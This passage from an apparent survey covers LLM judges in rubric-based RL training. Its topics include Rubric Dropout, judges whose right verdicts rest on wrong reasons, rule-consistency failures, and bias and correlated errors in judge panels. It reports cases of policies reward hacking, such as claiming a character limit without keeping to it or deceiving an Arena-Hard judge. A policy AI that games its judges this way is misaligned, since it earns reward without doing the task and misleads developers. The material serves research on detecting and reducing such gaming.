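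A generic criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics and earns the same reward at every training step, so a policy gains a lot by finding an easy way to meet it. Rubric Dropout randomly removes some criteria at each step but leaves at least three. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no additional judging.

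The sodium bicarbonate question from *Rubrics as Rewards*, described earlier, shows how this affects the reward. With all four criteria in the table, the dangerous response scored 0.43 and the safe one 0.57. Dropping the criterion about the formula lowers the dangerous response to 0.15 and raises the safe one to 0.85, because the dangerous response earned most of its reward from that criterion. But dropping the criterion about the correct dose gives the dangerous response 0.65 and the safe one 0.35, so the dangerous response scores higher on that step. Yang and colleagues mention protecting essential criteria from removal as a possible extension, but did not test it.

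Averaged over many steps, dropout doesn't change which response is ahead before GRPO rescales the scores. It does make some leads less steady. If each criterion has a probability f of removal, and a response leads its group's average by a weighted amount a_j on criterion j, then

average lead = (1 − f) × (a₁ + a₂ + …), and

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (a₁² + a₂² + …).

With f = 0.5, a response that leads by 4 on one criterion has the same average lead, 2, as a response that leads by 1 on each of four criteria, but the variance of its lead is 4 rather than 1. A response that depends on one shortcut therefore gets a less consistent reward. The researchers treat this as motivation for the method, since they have not shown that it causes the improvement.

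The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, along with the earlier peak of the run without dropout:

| Policy | Test | Peak without dropout | Later average without dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
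| 4B | Science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Every later average with dropout is below the peak of the corresponding run without it, so a developer who can use the stronger judge would do better to find the peak and stop training there. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when the decline begins. Removing too much also hurts performance. With about 60% removed, the 8B medical score was 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout.

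The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. The largest medical gain, from 23.2 to 26.2 for the 4B policy, did not appear in a second run, which scored 23.1. The researchers ran most other settings only once, but dropout helped in all six science comparisons, by up to 7 points.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria as a group. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Treating them as one block raises this to 50%. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of policy size and subject. The 2.8-point gain depends on the low second run just mentioned, and averaging both runs of each method in that setting reduces it to about 0.9 points.

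*Chasing the Tail*, another paper from Scale, reports that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce overoptimization, which seems to conflict with these results. Both can be true if the decline starts later with rubrics than with other rewards but still happens.

Better judging can solve only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) graded policies with a panel of three frontier models and separated two causes of failure. Sometimes the training judge gives credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet, which a stronger judge can correct. In other cases, even strong judges using the rubric favor responses that judges without it rate worse overall. This happens because the rubric leaves out something important, and randomly removing criteria can't fix that.

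## 2026: Whether judges' stated reasons and rules can be relied on

A judge's accuracy figure covers only its verdicts. A developer who wants to learn from its critiques also needs its reasons to be sound, and a developer who gives it rules needs it to apply each one consistently. In the earlier late-order apology example, one response is brief and accurate, while the other promises a discount that the user never mentioned. A judge might correctly prefer the accurate response but give a poor reason, such as that it "sounds warmer". It might also object to the promise when its only criterion rules out such promises, but overlook it when that criterion is one of 20.

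### A reward for the verdict also rewards lucky guesses

Judges such as J1 and RM-R1 learned from a reward for the verdict alone. This works fairly well in mathematics, where a bad method rarely produces the right number. But a pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. If a judge finds the decisive flaw in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts will be guesses. GRPO rewards those guesses as much as the sound judgments, so it also reinforces the critiques that came with the guesses.

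*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* estimates how often judges give a flawed critique when their verdict is right. The researchers compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same answer pairs in HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Among right verdicts, 26% had a flawed critique for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge correctly preferred the first of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It praised that answer's structure and said both answers were factually correct, but the human reviewer had objected to historical errors in the second.

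"Flawed" here means that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critique too different from the human one. In a small test on 49 critiques, Gemini classified 73% correctly without the human critique and 92% when it compared the core arguments of the two. The cheaper GPT-5 mini went from 49% to 86%. Asking another model whether a critique is sound is therefore a weak check without a human critique for comparison.

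### Matching a judge's reasons with people's reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned this comparison into a score. They sampled 250 examples from each of HelpSteer3's four areas, had GPT-5 split the human explanations into separate points, and kept examples with three to seven points. A judge lists its main reasons, typically five, and gives a verdict. A language model matches those reasons to the human points, using each reason at most once so that one vague remark can't count several times. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge's reasons match.

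In one example, a user wants advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human expert prefers the second response and makes four points:

- The first response never names the game.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
- It exceeds 100 characters.
- The second response leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both choose the second response. o3 matches three of the four points, while o3-mini matches none and praises the response for its emoji and for labeling its advertisements "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by adding the label without keeping to the limit.

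Among 19 models, those with similar accuracy often differed greatly in rationale consistency. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure, and even the best models reached only about 0.4. The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model hiding its goals, and their results show no such intent.

The ranking of models is more informative than the figure of 0.4. The ranking was similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing examples, and changing the model that did the matching barely affected the scores. A perfect score isn't a realistic standard, because a judge can give a valid reason that the human reviewer didn't mention, five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, and even two careful people would notice different things.

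### What training on reasons changes

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on the product of two rewards. The verdict reward is 1 or 0, so a wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons are. The reward for reasons is

R = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human points),

where the precision at a reason is the share of reasons up to that point in the list that match. Suppose the human made four points and the judge gives three reasons. If the first and third match, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29. A judge therefore earns more by putting the important reasons first.

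The comparison judges had the same training but only the verdict reward:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Rewarding the reasons therefore improved the verdicts too, especially on JudgeBench. The verdict reward alone lowered rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. Using both rewards raised it to 37.2% and 25.3%, so on creative writing the reward for reasons mainly prevented a decline.

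Before training, about 18% of the judge's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other. Training on verdicts raised that share to 62%, and adding the reward for reasons cut it to less than 0.1%. The researchers suggest that the judge trained on verdicts often picks a winner and then justifies the choice.

Training on reasons alone also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Agreement with human reasons can't prove that a judge's stated reasons determine its verdict, since the judge could learn to list what reviewers usually mention while choosing the winner in some other way. A more direct test is to change the intermediate reasoning and see whether the verdict changes with it, as the LatentGRM paper did with its blended embeddings.

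Training with the judge that had learned from both rewards also produced a better policy. On Arena-Hard v2, this policy scored 69.1% in creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. On the difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error ranges. Arena-Hard is scored by an AI judge, and a policy in the Meta and Yale study had scored very well on its creative writing prompts with responses that deceived the judge. The 7-point gain is therefore weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

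### Human critiques for a fifth of the data

Human explanations are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only labels. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, tries to get more use out of a limited number of explanations. It trains on 12,000 pairs with human critiques, all from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 pairs labeled only with the preferred answer.

A helper called MetaCritic works alongside the judge during training. One part of it reads a pair of responses and writes the key points that a good critique should make. Another part marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, the critique's score is

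q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

With three matched points and two missing ones, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. If the judge had misstated those two points, the score would be 6/10 = 0.60, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. A right verdict earns 1 plus a multiple of q, and a wrong verdict earns 0.

MetaCritic also helps when every sampled judgment of a pair is wrong, which would leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce. The judge tries again, given the key points and the marks on one of its failed critiques, but not the right verdict. If the new verdict is right, that judgment replaces the failed one. Developers don't need MetaCritic after training.

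The researchers tested two base models on seven benchmarks. The last two columns of the table show methods that use human critiques. The first method, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewards similarity to those critiques.

| Base model | Before training | Verdict reward only | Similarity reward | *EnGRICH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
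| Gemma3-12B | 63.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

The Gemma judge's critiques also improved. Among its correct verdicts, 17.1% had an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without the reward for key points. Such figures depend heavily on how strictly researchers define a match. The same judge scored only 19.4 out of 100 on a second measure of agreement with human critiques.

Nearly all of the gain in accuracy depended on extending the key points to pairs without human critiques. When the researchers used key points only on pairs with human critiques, the Gemma judge averaged 67.4, the same as the judge trained on verdicts alone. When they instead stopped training the model that writes key points before the judge's training began, the Gemma judge averaged 66.7, slightly below the verdict-only judge. On pairs without human critiques, the model that writes key points learns from whether they favor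 critiques with correct verdicts, so verdict labels still provide much of the training.

One of the policy tests, IFEval, uses programs instead of an AI judge to check whether responses follow instructions. A small policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge and 87.1% after training with the *EnGRICH* judge. The difference is modest and comes from only 100 training steps, but the policy can't have gained it by persuading an AI judge.

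### One rule alone and the same rule among 57

A judge that gives sound reasons in one judgment may still apply the same rule differently in the next. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge interprets a rule differently when it appears alongside other rules.

In one of their cases, an exhausted parent asks for a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI response calls it generally safe for short-term use, gives a dose range, and says that in the parent's place it would probably try it for a few weeks. When the researchers showed this exchange to Claude Haiku 5.5 with a single rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", it found a violation, citing the doses and the personal recommendation. When they gave it the full set of 57 rules, including that one,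 it considered the same concern and noted that the response didn't suggest asking a pediatrician. But it decided that this was at most a minor problem and concluded that the response broke no rule.

The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI models, five times each. A judge could answer yes (1), unsure (½) or no (0) to whether a response broke the rules. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, a consistent judge should satisfy

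verdict on the full set = highest verdict on any single rule.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings. Almost all of these differences were toward fewer violations when the judge saw the full set. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules, such as "Be warm", but all six judges were also less likely to report a violation of a rule against pursuing objectives other than the ones the model was given.

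The shift occurred in how the judges assessed each rule, before they combined those assessments into an overall verdict. When they had to list a verdict for every rule first, their overall verdict almost always agreed with the list.

Inconsistency also grew with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this growth would occur even if the judges' leniency stayed the same. Suppose a judge that sees one rule at a time raises a false alarm 2% of the time, independently for each rule. It would raise at least one in about 4% of exchanges with two rules and about 68% with 57. Even a correct verdict on the full set would therefore be inconsistent with the one-at-a-time verdicts in most exchanges that broke no rule.

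The direct comparison of individual rules is better evidence of leniency, but it can't show which verdict is right. A judge that sees only "Be creative" may object to a plain factual answer that it would accept if it saw the full set of rules. Liao and colleagues have no correct labels for these rules. They do cite RubricEval, a benchmark on which checking each criterion in a separate call gave better results than checking them all in one.

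### Three attempts to make judges consistent

The simplest remedy was to require judges to give a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict. Compared with looser instructions, this reduced inconsistency for three of the six judges and increased it for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

Training worked better. The researchers used GRPO to reward Gemma-4-31B when its verdict on the full set of rules agreed with what its earlier, separate verdicts implied. On new exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, so it hadn't reached agreement by relaxing its separate judgments. Its average reasoning length also rose from 1,600 tokens to 2,200. However, this training treats the separate verdicts as the standard, so if they are too strict, the judge learns to be too strict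 about the full set.

The third remedy changed the rules but not the judge. Gemma-4-31B, which also served as the judge, revised the rules for clarity and searched for cases that remained ambiguous. The two best revisions made 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges consistent and about 4% inconsistent. Both added rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

Ranking rules by priority isn't enough to make judges reliably consistent. When the researchers restored the ranking from OpenAI's original document, three judges became more consistent and two less so. Even when the researchers didn't count missed violations of lower-ranked rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges.

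### What this means for principles a model writes itself

DeepSeek-GRM writes several principles and applies them in the same judgment, so how strictly it applies one may depend on the others. If "keeping to the facts" appears beside "brevity" in one sample and beside "generosity to the customer" in another, the judge may treat the same false promise differently. A developer can't tell from a principle's wording how much a violation will lower the score. Voting would average out some of this variation, but it wouldn't remove a general tendency to excuse violations when there are several principles.

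The Princeton results don't show how large the effect is for a reward model trained to write its own principles, because none of the six judges was one. The four criteria that DeepSeek-GRM wrote for the neuroscience review are also far fewer than 57 rules. DeepSeek-GRM gives its principles weights, so it is supposed to trade one off against another, whereas a single violation decided the outcome in the Princeton test. Leniency matters less when a judge compares responses, because raising every score equally doesn't change the ranking, but it does harm when it excuses a serious flaw that only one response has.

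Long rubrics, such as some in RubricHub, are a closer parallel. A judge that checks every criterion in one call may excuse violations that it would catch if it checked each criterion separately. Liao and colleagues suspect that training models with rewards for one rule at a time makes the inconsistency worse, but they leave open whether a more consistent judge would train a better policy.

### Position, length and self-preference in recent tests

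The biases that researchers found in judges in 2023 are still measurable. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, showed them pairs of responses in both orders. On average, they favored the first position in all five languages and on every criterion. In English, they gave the same verdict in both orders 60.3% of the time, chose whichever response came first 18.9% of the time, and chose whichever came second 2.2% of the time. In Urdu, they were consistent 73.4% of the time, so a result in one language may not apply to another.

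Length bias varied more from judge to judge. *PRIMEAPE* measures it relative to people's preferences, since people may have good reason to prefer a longer answer. GPT-4o-mini favored longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama-3.3-70B 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored them about 2 points less than people did. These four aren't among the strongest models of 2026, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

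Self-preference is harder to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers highly because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same medical answer. If a model gives its own answers an average rank of 1.8, for example, and other judges give those answers 2.5, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. The study also subtracts the effect of position from each rank.

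*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling an answer as written by the judge or by another model biases verdicts in both directions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a judge may also favor its wider model family. This is a particular concern in training, where the judge and the policy often come from the same family.

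A judge may choose the wrong answer because it is biased or because it can't tell which answer is better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates these causes by measuring bias only on pairs that the judge originally got right. If an irrelevant change then makes the judge choose the wrong answer, lack of ability is a less likely explanation.

### Why resampling can't remove a bias

Suppose a short answer deserves one point more than a long one. Each sampled judgment adds a random error to that gap, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A judge with a length bias also adds 1.5 points to the long answer every time, which turns the average gap into half a point in favor of the wrong answer. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance of choosing the short answer is:

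| Judgments averaged | No length bias | Length bias of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 40% |
| 16 | 98% | 16% |
| 64 | More than 99.9% | 2% |

Averaging more samples from a judge reduces random error but not bias, so a biased judge makes the same errors more consistently. Swapping the order of the answers can cancel position bias but not length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

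A panel of models could help if their biases differ. Three models with length biases of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 points have an average bias of 0.5, which is smaller than the true gap, so enough judgments from all three would pick the right answer. If all three have a bias of 1.5, the panel is no better than one model.

### Nine models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. The correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

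n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel did no better than its best member on two of three datasets and was effectively level on the other:

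| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on almost every such item. Better weighting of the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

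These questions are unlike typical requests to a chatbot, and the sample deliberately included many that people disagreed on. Some shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority answers. But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench pairs, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes.

The best single judge is also a demanding baseline, because a developer needs labeled data to identify it. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points. This helps reconcile the result with a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues that favored panels of smaller models, since Kohli describes that study as comparing panels with the average judge. A panel can protect a developer from choosing a poor judge, but it may add little once the developer has found a good one.

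*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports similar results for grading with rubrics. The median score of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets. In 82 of the 83 cases examined where Jev, a specialized decision model, was confidently wrong, the median of three language models was the same wrong answer.

Agreement within a panel is therefore limited evidence that a claim is true. *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to identify when a panel's judges are likely to share a factual mistake, and sends the panel's risky approvals to a verifier that checks the claim against evidence. Unlike another vote, this check can introduce information that none of the judges had.
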